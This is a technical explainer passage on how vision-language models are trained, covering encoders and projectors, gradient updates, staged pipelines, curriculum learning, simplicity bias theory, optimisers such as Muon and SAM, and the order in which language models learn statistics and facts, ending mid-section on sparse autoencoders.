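# Training dynamics of vision-language models: how data order and gradients shape what they learn

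## How vision-language models are trained

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or the total on a scanned invoice. Some also produce images. Like any neural network, it has many numerical parameters, which start at random values and are adjusted a little at a time during training until the outputs become useful. Researchers who study training dynamics examine this process instead of the finished model, including what changes first, what changes late, and how much the result depends on the order of the data. Developers choose the data, the shape of the network and the rule for adjusting the parameters, but they do not choose what the parameters come to encode (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

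### One image and one question

Most of these models have three parts. The image encoder cuts a picture into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector (a list of perhaps a thousand numbers). The language backbone is a large language model, a type of network called a transformer, in which each position in a sequence can draw on the positions before it. The projector is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the kind the backbone takes as input. The backbone is usually much larger than the other two parts. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team that range from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, with an encoder of 300 or 400 million parameters and a projector of two layers.

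Suppose the picture shows a bus, the question is "What colour is the bus?" and the answer in the training data is "red". The encoder E turns the image x into patch vectors V = E(x), and the projector P maps each of them separately, giving Z = P(V). The backbone splits the question q into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each in a table of embeddings. It then takes the two sequences end to end,

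[Z ; emb(q)]

and, as *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) sets out, treats the projected patches exactly as if they were token embeddings. Images take up a lot of room in this sequence. For *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), a report from a Tencent team, the developers sampled 20,000 images and found a mean of 438 positions per image. The question about the bus needs about half a dozen.

At every position the backbone outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If "red" got 0.25 the loss is 1.39, and if it got 0.9 the loss is 0.11. For an answer of M tokens y(1) to y(M), training averages:

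L = −(1/M) Σ log p( y(j) | Z, q, y(1), …, y(j−1) )

Image patches are not prediction targets, except in models that also generate images. *More Than Seeing* (2026) computes the loss only on text tokens, even for a model that trains on images from the start. *GroundingPI* (2026), which trains a model to locate objects in images, computes the loss on every token of text-only documents, but only on the response tokens of examples with an image. The encoder and projector are therefore corrected only to the extent that changing them would make the target text more predictable. If the model can nearly predict the answer from the question alone, the probability p it gives the correct token is already close to 1, and the correction is small.

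### The update

One training step changes the parameters by the rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) g(t)

Here θ(t) is the full list of parameters after t steps. The gradient g(t) holds one number for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly, so subtracting it moves the parameters downhill. The learning rate η(t) scales the step, and its schedule says how it changes over the run. An algorithm called backpropagation obtains the gradient by the chain rule, starting at the loss and working backwards. For the encoder's parameters θ_E this reads

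∂L/∂θ_E = ∂L/∂Z · ∂Z/∂V · ∂V/∂θ_E

which means that any correction to the encoder has to come back through the backbone and the projector first.

The gradient from a single picture of a bus is a poor guide to what helps in general, so each step averages the gradients from a batch of examples. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives typical small-scale values: batches of 1,024 image–text pairs and a learning rate of 10⁻³ while only the projector trains, then batches of 256 once the backbone trains too. With batches of 1,024, one pass through its 558,000 pairs takes about 545 updates. Large runs also process the gradient before applying it. Youtu-VL 2.0 uses an optimiser called Muon, which averages recent gradients and then evens out the size of the resulting update across directions. The rule above still describes the step if g(t)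 stands for the processed gradient.

The rule already shows why data order can matter at all. Take two batches, A and B, and a fixed learning rate. The first update uses A's gradient at θ, but the second uses B's gradient at wherever the first one ended. To second order in η, doing A then B ends at a point that differs from doing B then A by

η² ( H_B g_A − H_A g_B )

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of each batch's loss, that is, the rate at which its gradient changes as the parameters move. With η around 10⁻⁵, one swap is negligible. A hundred thousand steps of A followed by a hundred thousand of B is another matter, because by the time B arrives the parameters may be far from where they began.

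Theorists often let the steps shrink towards zero while their number grows to match. The rule then becomes a differential equation,

dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ)

with the time τ equal to the sum of the learning rates so far. This idealisation is called gradient flow. It is easier to analyse than real training: on a fixed loss the value of L can never rise along the path, and for some simple networks the equation has an exact solution. It also leaves out the noise of batches and the effects of finite steps, including the η² term above. In this limit well-shuffled data have no order left to matter, although a deliberate change in the data partway through still does, since it changes L itself.

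Engineers also use "gradient flow" to mean the passage of gradients backwards through the parts of a network. They ask, for example, whether a gradient reaches the encoder. A frozen part is not updated, but gradients may still pass through it. When developers train only the projector, gradients pass back through the whole frozen backbone, update the projector and stop there.

An, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, that once gradients reach the encoder, a single learning rate tends to be too high for it and too low for the backbone. They point to CogVLM, a 2023 model that gave its encoder a tenth of the base rate. *GroundingPI* uses the same ratio, with 10⁻⁶ for the encoder and 10⁻⁵ for the backbone. Papers agree less on the projector's rate. *GroundingPI* also sets it at 10⁻⁶, while *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal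 Large Language Models* sets it at 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher, with the same backbone rate of 10⁻⁵.

### The usual stages

Vision-language models are trained in stages. Each stage sets the data, which parts of the model are updated, and their learning rates. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists the common stages as encoder pretraining, projector alignment, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The backbone also has its own prior training.

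Encoder pretraining normally uses image-caption pairs and a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this as the first step in training Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL. One exception is Kimi K3, a large Chinese model whose encoder, according to *Youtu-VL 2.0*, learned from scratch by next-token prediction.

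The backbone goes through text pretraining, which uses the same next-token loss on text alone. Token budgets vary widely. *LoopVL* (2026) reports 75 billion tokens for a research model, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports 15 trillion for Kimi K2, the language model on which Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5. Many developers add mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on smaller and more carefully selected data. Some papers use the term differently. *V-GIFT* (2026) applies it to training the whole model on high-quality image–text pairs before instruction tuning, and *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* uses it for the projector-only stage.

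That projector-only stage, called projector alignment, keeps both large networks frozen and trains mostly on captions. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested how much data it needs. It followed the recipe of LLaVA-1.5, a widely copied open model, with a backbone of 1.4 billion parameters, and tried 11 fractions of two alignment datasets. Scores on 16 benchmarks levelled off after a small number of samples. The paper proposes that alignment only moves image vectors into roughly the right region of the backbone's input space, and that later joint training makes the finer adjustments. This is plausible, but the backbone was tiny by current standards, and developers of larger models use far more data for this stage, about 15.5 billion tokens in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) and 67 billion in Qwen3-VL. The explanation also depends on joint training coming afterwards.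 In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, the projector is the only part that is ever trained, so all the adaptation to images has to happen there.

In the next stage, visual instruction tuning, each example has an image, an instruction and a response, and the loss is computed only on the response. Training updates either the whole model or only the projector and the backbone. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The training data then depend on the current parameters θ(t), because a different checkpoint would generate different answers.

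Not every developer follows the whole list. *Kimi K2.5* describes fine-tuning on text alone, then reinforcement learning on tasks that need the image, such as counting objects and reading charts. In preliminary experiments, adding visual examples to the fine-tuning gave much worse results on visual tasks that require tool use. The developers suggest that a lack of good visual data may be the cause.

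### Late and early fusion

Late fusion joins a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model. Early fusion trains one model on text and images together from or near the start of training. Qwen3-VL is a well-documented example of late fusion, and Youtu-VL 2.0, from November 2026, is a recent example of early fusion.

| Model and stage | Data | Tokens | Sequence length |
|---|---|---|---|
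| Qwen3-VL, stage 0 | captions, visual knowledge, text in images | 67 billion | 8,192 |
| Qwen3-VL, stage 1 | image–text and text-only | about 1 trillion | 8,192 |
| Qwen3-VL, stage 2 | more text-only, more video | about 1 trillion | 32,768 |
| Qwen3-VL, stage 3 | long videos and documents | 100 billion | 262,144 |
| Youtu-VL 2.0, stage 1 | 10% multimodal | 9.7 trillion | 4K |
| Youtu-VL 2.0, stage 2 | 15% multimodal | 3.3 trillion | 4K |
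| Youtu-VL 2.0, stage 3 | 12.5% multimodal | 1.2 trillion | 32K |
| Youtu-VL 2.0, stage 4 | 12.5% multimodal | 650 billion | 128K |
| Youtu-VL 2.0, stage 5 | 12.5% multimodal | 350 billion | 256K |

The Qwen team started from finished Qwen3 language models. They trained only the projector in stage 0 and every part after that. They then used fine-tuning on long worked solutions, distillation from stronger models and reinforcement learning. Qwen has since released newer models, but this staged approach is still in use. *LoopVL* (September 2026), for example, pretrained a language model, trained only the connection to a frozen encoder, and then trained the backbone and that connection together.

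The Youtu-VL 2.0 backbone was trained on images from the first step. About 1.7 trillion of its 15.2 trillion training tokens, or 11%, were multimodal. Youtu-VL 2.0 is a base model with 32 billion parameters, so the table includes no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning for it. "Early" describes only the backbone, because the encoder was taken already trained from Qwen3-VL. The encoder was frozen at first, then trained at a reduced learning rate.

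Papers define early and late fusion differently, which matters when comparing their results. An and colleagues recognise three classes. They reserve "late fusion" for designs in which gradients never reach the encoder, and "early fusion" for those that map every kind of input into one shared space without a separate frozen encoder. They call everything between mid-fusion, including Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5. By that standard, Youtu-VL 2.0 would hardly count as early fusion either. The model in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) is a purer case, since it has no pretrained encoder and uses a single layer to turn patches into embeddings. Kimi K2.5 is harder to classify. Its developers call it native and kept the ratio of text to images constant through 15 trillion tokens of joint training, but they started from a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of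 text. On the two-way definition, that is late fusion with an unusually long joint phase. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, early fusion integrates the two inputs more tightly but requires more image–text data and carries some risk of instability early in training.

### Curricula and checkpoints

All of these pipelines put data in a deliberate order. Bengio, Louradour, Collobert and Weston gave the idea its name in *Curriculum Learning* (2009), along with a formal definition. Let P(z) be the distribution of training examples that the model should eventually master, and let W_λ(z), between 0 and 1, be the weight on example z when the curriculum has reached point λ. The model then trains on

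Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

and λ runs up to 1, where every weight is 1 and Q equals P. The sequence counts as a curriculum if the entropy of Q_λ keeps rising, so that the examples grow more varied, and if no example's weight ever falls. In one of their experiments a small network learned to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to rectangles, ellipses and triangles in general.

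The term "curriculum" is now used more loosely than in its 2009 definition. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* calls its seven fine-tuning stages a curriculum because they introduce new kinds of input one after another and lengthen the context. A pipeline that drops its caption data once the projector is aligned does not meet the 2009 definition, because the weight on those captions falls to zero. For vision-language models, it is more useful to define a curriculum broadly, as any deliberate, non-random order of training data, whether by difficulty, quality or type. A data schedule is more specific. It is the rule that sets each kind of data's share of a batch at each point in training. The schedule of Youtu-VL 2.0 fixes the number of image–text examples for every step, although the number of image tokens still varies with image size.

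Researchers need more than a model's final parameters to find out how any of this affects it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of θ(t) from one moment in training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume a run after a crash, so they also store the optimiser's state and the position in the data. A resumed run closely matches the original, but not exactly. When restarts of the Youtu-VL 2.0 run repeated some steps, the loss differed by a median of about 2 parts in 10,000.

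Most companies keep their intermediate checkpoints private, so research on training relies heavily on two public suites. Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023, has 16 language models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. Models trained on the same version of the corpus received the data in the same order, and anyone can reconstruct which text went into which batch. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, began in 2024 with models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, released with their training data, code and hundreds of checkpoints. Later versions reach 32 billion parameters and include a mid-training phase. Both suites are text-only, so researchers who want to study how a model's image processing develops usually have to train a model themselves and save checkpoints. On an academic budget, that model has to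 be small.

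## Why gradient descent learns simple patterns first

Even when developers shuffle the training data instead of choosing its order, a network usually learns a few simple regularities first and finer ones later. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. For one kind of network, the mathematics is simple enough to calculate when it will learn each regularity.

### Two layers and one equation

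A linear network multiplies its input by matrices and does nothing else. With two layers, its output is

ŷ = W₂ W₁ x

A single matrix could compute the same function, but two layers learn it differently, because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of the other. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the consequences. They assumed whitened inputs, meaning that the components of x are uncorrelated and all vary equally. How the squared error changes with the weights then depends on the data only through one matrix C, the average of y xᵀ, which records how each output varies with each input. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, splits C into separate patterns:

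C = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern links a direction v in the input to a direction u in the output. Its strength s is larger when the two occur together more often or more strongly.

To reproduce a pattern, the network needs a weight p from the input direction into the hidden layer and a weight q from there to the output direction. Under gradient flow these obey

τ dp/dt = q (s − pq)
τ dq/dt = p (s − pq)

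where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The network's own version of the pattern has strength a = pq. By the product rule, τ da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). If p and q start out equal they stay equal, so p² + q² = 2a and

τ da/dt = 2a (s − a)

The factor a on the right explains the wait. While a is close to zero, so is its rate of growth, however large the remaining error s − a may be. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate proportional to s, and it levels off as a approaches s. Solving the equation from a starting value a₀ gives the time at which the pattern reaches half its full strength:

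t = (τ/2s) ln( (s − a₀)/a₀ )

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a pattern with s = 4 reaches the halfway point at t = 1.04, and a pattern with s = 1 reaches it at t = 3.45.

| Share of full strength | s = 4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 2.35 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 3.45 |
| 90% | 1.31 | 4.55 |

When the strong pattern is half complete, the weak one is 0.8% complete. The part of the loss that training can remove is half the sum of (s − a)², so it starts at 8.5, drops to about 0.5, plateaus, and then drops again. Learning takes longer from a smaller starting value. With a₀ at one millionth, the halfway points move to 1.90 and 6.91.

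A one-layer network with the same whitened inputs learns both patterns at the same relative rate. Its equation is τ da/dt = s − a, so both reach half strength at t = 0.69. The order comes from multiplying weights together, which every deep network does.

Besides whitened inputs, the derivation assumes a small learning rate and starting weights arranged so that each pattern has its own direction in the hidden layer and does not compete with the others. Saxe and colleagues checked how much this matters by simulating a linear network with 32 hidden units from small random weights, and then a nonlinear one with tanh units, whose output flattens out for large inputs. The training set had 32 items whose features followed a branching tree, like a biological classification. Both networks followed the predicted curves fairly closely, but the researchers warned that the match for the nonlinear network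 was probably particular to this problem.

### From one saddle to the next

The loss has flat stretches because training from small weights passes close to one saddle after another, and slows down near each. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but a small step in the right direction would lower the loss. The first saddle is where all the weights are zero, because both derivatives are zero when p and q are both zero. A network that started there would never move. At the next saddle, the network has learned the strongest pattern perfectly and none of the others, and at the one after that, it has learned only the two strongest.

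*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this picture beyond linear networks. If a narrow network has trained until its gradient is zero, and we add a unit whose weights are all zero, then for many common types of unit the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. The best solution of every narrower network is therefore also a point where the wider network's gradient is zero, usually a saddle. There are also paths between these points. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, so a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. On this account, a simple function is one that needs few units, where a unit is a hidden neuron in an ordinary layer, a filter in a convolutional network, or an attention head in a transformer.

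Zhang and colleagues found two separate causes for units joining in one at a time. In linear networks the cause is the data, as above, and all the hidden units grow together, along the strongest pattern first. In linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax step that turns scores into weights summing to 1, the cause is the random starting weights. Growth there resembles the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t), so a small early lead becomes a large one. If one head starts at 0.002 and another at 0.001, the first reaches 1 at t = 499, when the second has only roughly doubled, to about 0.002.

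The two causes lead to different predictions, and simulations matched them. Giving all the patterns equal strength removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in linear attention. Adding heads sped up learning in linear attention, while adding hidden units did little for linear networks. More heads help because more random draws leave smaller gaps between starting values.

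The theory also predicts when the stages should disappear. Large random starting weights put a network far from the paths between saddles, and its loss then falls smoothly. Tanh networks start out along a single pattern but probably do not go on from saddle to saddle in general. The full analysis of the dynamics covers only two-layer networks, though there are partial results for deeper ones. One of these concerns networks of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and are common in practice. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves that along the best direction out of the first saddle, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This is a bias towards a single pattern, but the guarantee is weak, because even at the sixteenth layer the guaranteed factor is only 2.

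### What carries over to attention

In an attention head, the query and key matrices set how much each position draws on every other, and the value matrix determines what it takes from them. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, studied which of these matrices change first during training. They analysed a one-layer transformer with a yes-or-no output, starting from very small random weights of size ε.

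When the query and key weights are tiny, every position attends to all the others equally. The first term in the loss that depends on the parameters is then of order ε³. It contains the value matrix and the two feed-forward matrices that follow it, but no query or key weights, so those three matrices train first. The rows of the value matrix line up along a single direction, which Chen and Luo call condensation. That direction is the sum of the token vectors from all the "yes" examples minus the sum from the "no" examples. At this stage the model sorts inputs by which tokens they contain, regardless of position. Once these matrices have nearly settled, the query and key matrices start to grow. The equations governing their growth are linear at this point, and growth along the strongest direction dominates. The paper calls this rank collapse, meaning that each matrix, once rescaled, comes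 to represent essentially one pattern, not that training has failed.

Both stages require more than small weights. Condensation also depends on a condition about the signs and alignment of the weights, and rank collapse on the assumption that the outer matrices have settled while the query and key weights are still small. Chen and Luo tested both assumptions on synthetic data. The condition for condensation held almost everywhere within 200 steps. They trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately, so the stages do not seem to require pure gradient flow. The stages appeared in the same order in a two-layer transformer trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but that model had no layer normalisation, the rescaling of activations that nearly all large transformers use.

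*Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows the process further in a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token in an artificial language with one very common token and several rare ones. Each token either repeats the previous one, with probability λ, or is drawn at random with fixed frequencies π. When the weights start small, training goes through four stages.

The token embeddings and the output matrix first condense to a single direction again, this time determined by the overall token frequencies π. The model then predicts these frequencies whatever the context, which is a first step in the order in which language models learn word statistics. This point is a saddle, and the model can leave it only by changing its attention. The query and key weights grow exponentially, and every token attends mostly to the common one (focus). This growth in turn pushes the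 embeddings of the common token and the rare tokens in opposite directions, and the rare tokens attend less to the common one (dilution). In the fourth stage, a new embedding direction emerges and the model begins to distinguish the rare tokens from one another.

The last of these stages depends on the rare tokens having slightly different frequencies. If their frequencies were equal, the model would not move in a new direction under the linearised equations. A difference of size δ creates an instability that grows at a rate proportional to δ, so small differences in the data can cause long delays. In an experiment with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, the cycle repeated as the model moved on to the second most common token and then the others. Chen and colleagues saw similar rises and falls in attention with the same one-layer model on WikiText and on TinyStories, a set of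 very simple stories. The proofs rely on linear approximations near each saddle and do not cover models with multiple layers, multiple attention heads or layer normalisation.

Attention heads do not have to start learning one at a time. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) analyses gradient flow for a one-layer model that solves several regression tasks from examples in its input. It predicts a slow warm-up, then one sudden drop in the loss. Around the time of that drop, each head specialises in its own task.

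### An optimiser that does not wait

These results all assume plain gradient descent or something close to it. Muon, the optimiser used to train Youtu-VL 2.0, changes the outcome. For each weight matrix, it takes the gradient G, with singular value decomposition G = U S Vᵀ, and aims to apply the update U Vᵀ, which sets every non-zero singular value to 1. Theorists study an idealised version, spectral gradient descent, which computes U Vᵀ exactly and omits Muon's averaging over past gradients.

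In the two-layer linear network, p and q then grow at a constant rate of 1 regardless of s, so a = t² from a start near zero. All patterns grow at the same rate, and each stops growing when a reaches its strength s, at t = √s. The pattern with s = 1 is complete at t = 1, when the pattern with s = 4 is only a quarter complete. The stronger pattern finishes last, at t = 2, whereas under gradient descent it finishes first. These times are not comparable with the earlier ones because the update has a different scale.

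This should help models learn anything rare. The result builds on an analysis of spectral descent by Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*. They studied data in which a class's strength is proportional to its share of the examples. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR, a set of small photographs, with some classes 20 times as common as others. Muon did better on the rare classes than two optimisers that normalise the gradient in other ways, especially early in training, and about equally well on the common ones. For text, *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reviews similar findings that Muon learns rare classes better than Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, and matches it on frequent ones.

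Whether equal speed helps generalisation is more contentious. Critics of simplicity bias argue that the simplest feature may be the wrong one. According to *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), when several features each predict the label perfectly, networks rely on the simplest and ignore the others. The classifiers stayed perfectly accurate when the complex features were scrambled, but fell to chance when the simple one was. Vasudeva and colleagues reported a case where Muon helps, using handwritten digits coloured so that colour matched the label in 99% of the training images. On test images where the colour was misleading, Muon improved much sooner than the other two optimisers.

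Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested a case with the opposite result. They added one bright pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position revealed the label, and trained a small convolutional network with either Muon or stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain update rule applied to batches. The SGD model relied on the digit's shape for much longer. When shape and pixel pointed to different labels, the final SGD model more often chose the label matching the shape, while the final Muon model more often chose the one matching the pixel. They also varied the pixel's brightness. On digits with no pixel, SGD was more accurate when the training pixel was faint, and Muon was more accurate when it was bright.

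These results are consistent if gradient descent learns strong patterns first, whether or not they are simple. A single pixel is about as simple as a visual feature can be, but gradient descent learns a faint one late because its pattern is weak. In the coloured digits, colour accounts for the strongest patterns, so gradient descent learns it first, and Muon has an advantage because it learns patterns at a more even pace. An optimiser's bias protects against a misleading feature only if that feature is weaker than the one that matters. In a vision-language model, the question text may well be a stronger predictor than the image, and linear networks with two modalities show a similar competition between modalities.

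Dragutinović and colleagues also found a drawback of spectral optimisers that is unrelated to misleading features. They gave a linear network seven input formats and seven output formats for the same underlying task and trained it on 14 of the 49 combinations. It fitted the training data with both plain SGD and spectral descent. With SGD, it learned the common task and got the unseen combinations right, using a shared hidden layer of rank about 4, the minimum the task needs. With spectral descent, it memorised the combinations it had seen. In another test, a two-layer transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon it did poorly. They propose that learning one thing at a time makes a network reuse what it has already learned, whereas learning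 everything at once lets each case have its own solution. Their theorem for linear attention is consistent with this, since all the heads learn together under spectral descent.

These are toy tasks chosen to expose the difference, and the paper has no large-scale test. SGD is also not a practical alternative for large language models, because training with it at that scale is unstable.

### Looking uphill first

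Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) changes the pace in a different way. Before each update it takes a small step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The aim is to find solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, compared it with gradient descent on linear attention. Early in the learning of a feature that varies with strength λ, the weight v of the responsible head follows

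gradient descent: τ dv/dt = λ² v²
SAM: τ dv/dt = λ² v² − (2ρ/√3) λ² v

The extra term slows every feature down, but it slows strong features by a slightly larger proportion. Strong features need a smaller final weight, so they spend more of their growth at small v, where the term has the most effect. Gangavarapu and colleagues proved that this makes learning times more even under SAM, provided that ρ is less than about 0.87 times the starting weight.

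The theorem establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. For two features of strength 2 and 1, with starting weights of 0.01, final weights of about 0.4 and 0.5, and a drag coefficient 2ρ/√3 of 0.005, the paper's formulas give a ratio of learning times of 4.021 for gradient descent and 4.015 for SAM. The paper's simulations show a clearer difference, along with lower test loss, so the early phase covered by the proof is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

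A version of SAM adapted to language models took over six times as long as AdamW and used twice the memory to fine-tune a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Researchers therefore tried to get the same benefit by changing the data. They briefly trained a 70-million-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, marked the 38% of examples whose loss was slow to fall, and repeated those examples when fine-tuning text-only models of 0.6 to 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by up to 18% in relative terms, with both AdamW and Muon. Repeating random examples instead made little difference, and repeating easy ones made results worse, which rules out extra training steps as the cause. It is less clear that the gain comes from reduced simplicity bias, since hard problems may simply teach more mathematics.

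### What the idealisations leave out

Large models rarely show the clean, staircase-shaped learning curve of the two-layer network. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because a model that learns an enormous number of patterns of gradually varying strength would have a small rise for each one, and their sum could look smooth. But without clear steps, the theory is harder to test. Singular learning theory, a statistical treatment of such degenerate landscapes, is one attempt to find hidden stages from other measurements.

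The theory's assumption about initial weights is a more serious gap for vision-language models. Nearly all the theorems assume that training begins with small random weights, but in late fusion only the projector starts from random weights. A pretrained start does not rule out stages, since Zhang and colleagues also found plateaus in linear networks that began with large, low-rank weights. But they had to place those weights close to one of the special paths, and the theory does not show that a pretrained backbone is close to one.

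The derivations also assume a fixed data distribution, so they do not cover what happens when a developer changes the mixture partway through training. The counting experiment offers limited evidence on this question. Dragutinović and colleagues tried to restore the missing generalisation under Muon by ordering the training data, which did not help, but controlling which weights learned first did. In that two-layer model, ordering the data could not replace the learning order that gradient descent produces on its own.

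## The order in which language models acquire knowledge and features

Researchers can use saved checkpoints to test whether language models trained on ordinary text also learn simple patterns before complex ones. The simplest pattern in a text is how often each token appears. The next simplest is how often one token follows another. For example, "York" is fairly rare in general but common after "New". Researchers call a run of n tokens an n-gram, a single token a unigram and a pair a bigram.

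### From single words to longer sequences

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on two kinds of artificial text. For unigram text, they drew every token independently, according to its frequency in Pythia's training corpus. For bigram text, they drew each token based only on the one before it. A model that knows only token frequencies can predict unigram text as well as any model can. The loss reached its low point on unigram text before it did on bigram text, and both low points came between steps 64 and 256 of a 143,000-step training run.

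The loss then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that gibberish lacks. In the larger models, it later fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this fall to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without its parameters changing. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss fell at about the same time as in-context learning emerged, though that is only a correlation.

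Image classifiers learned in a similar order. Belrose and colleagues edited small photographs so that the averages and correlations of their pixels matched those of a different class. A picture of an aeroplane might have the colour statistics of a bird, for example. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% expected by chance. Later in training, the networks relied on these statistics much less.

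The order does not seem to depend on the transformer design. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 checkpoints of transformers and the recurrent designs Mamba and RWKV. In every model, predictions came to resemble unigram statistics, then bigram statistics, and so on up to sequences of five words. Three simple quantities (a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86% to 98% of the variation in word probabilities when the influence of frequency peaked. They still explained at least half at the end of training, even in the largest models.

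Michaelov and colleagues suggest that these phases depend more on the task of predicting the next word than on the architecture. The evidence is strongest for transformers, since the Mamba and RWKV models had only 130 to 169 million parameters and saw about 2 billion tokens. The timing of the phases varied much more than their order. Models that processed about half a million tokens per step generally reached each phase in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which processed 2 million per step, so the timing cannot depend only on the number of tokens seen.

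### One million learning curves

*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) tracks individual predictions, because an average over a whole corpus hides the differences between them. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model five times, each time with different starting weights and a different shuffle of the same 5.1 billion tokens of English, and saved 222 checkpoints per run. At each checkpoint they measured the loss on the same one million tokens of text held out from training.

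After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 87% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, the models mostly wrote coherent but often repetitive sentences.

The researchers defined the age of acquisition of each prediction as the training step at which its smoothed loss curve first fell halfway from chance level to its minimum. The token's frequency alone explained 76% of the variation in age of acquisition, and adding five other properties of the token and its context raised this only to 78%. The measure can be misleading because some tokens in improbable sequences reached their lowest loss within the first 1,000 steps and their loss then rose, so they count as learned early although the model never predicted them well.

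Many single-token curves had sudden drops and rises that did not appear in the overall loss. The curves were also repeatable across runs. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Since the five runs used different data orders, a jump that appears in all of them cannot come from a particular batch. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. This inference is reasonable, but they reached it by elimination and did not identify the prerequisites.

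They call a lasting rise in loss "forgetting", although the model may be improving overall. For example, a model that stops guessing frequent words everywhere will do worse in the few places where such a guess was right. Tokens that were easy to predict from the previous four words were forgotten less, and this local predictability explained more of the variation in forgetting than token frequency did.

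### Facts arrive late

A fact such as the capital of Japan takes longer to learn than common phrases. Okada, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *LensLapse*, gave Pythia-70M the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" at 38 checkpoints. The probability of "Tokyo" stayed near zero until about step 1,000. "Tokyo" first became the top prediction at step 8,000, after roughly 16 billion tokens, but lost that position for most of steps 12,000 to 56,000. It was the top prediction at 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and its final probability was 8%. The probability of "the" rose in the middle of training and then fell, which suggests that the model's recall of the fact was competing with a tendency to predict frequent words.

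The same model first completed a line of code correctly at step 1,000, handled idioms and grammatical agreement at steps 2,000 to 3,000, and produced "Washington" at step 32,000. These results come from a handful of prompts in a tiny model, but Barez and colleagues report the same broad order from a 2021 study by Liu and others, in which linguistic knowledge came early, factual and commonsense knowledge accumulated slowly, and reasoning stayed weak throughout pretraining.

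The survey also reports that Zucchet and others (2025) found a long plateau in factual learning. The plateau's length and flatness depend on how often different entities, such as people or places, appear in the data. A developer might therefore be able to make factual recall emerge earlier by changing those frequencies, without adding new facts. A flat score on factual questions partway through training is also hard to interpret, because the model may still be on the plateau.

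### Following a feature between checkpoints

Loss curves show when a prediction improves, but not what changed inside the model. To study those changes, researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that represent something identifiable, such as plural nouns. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

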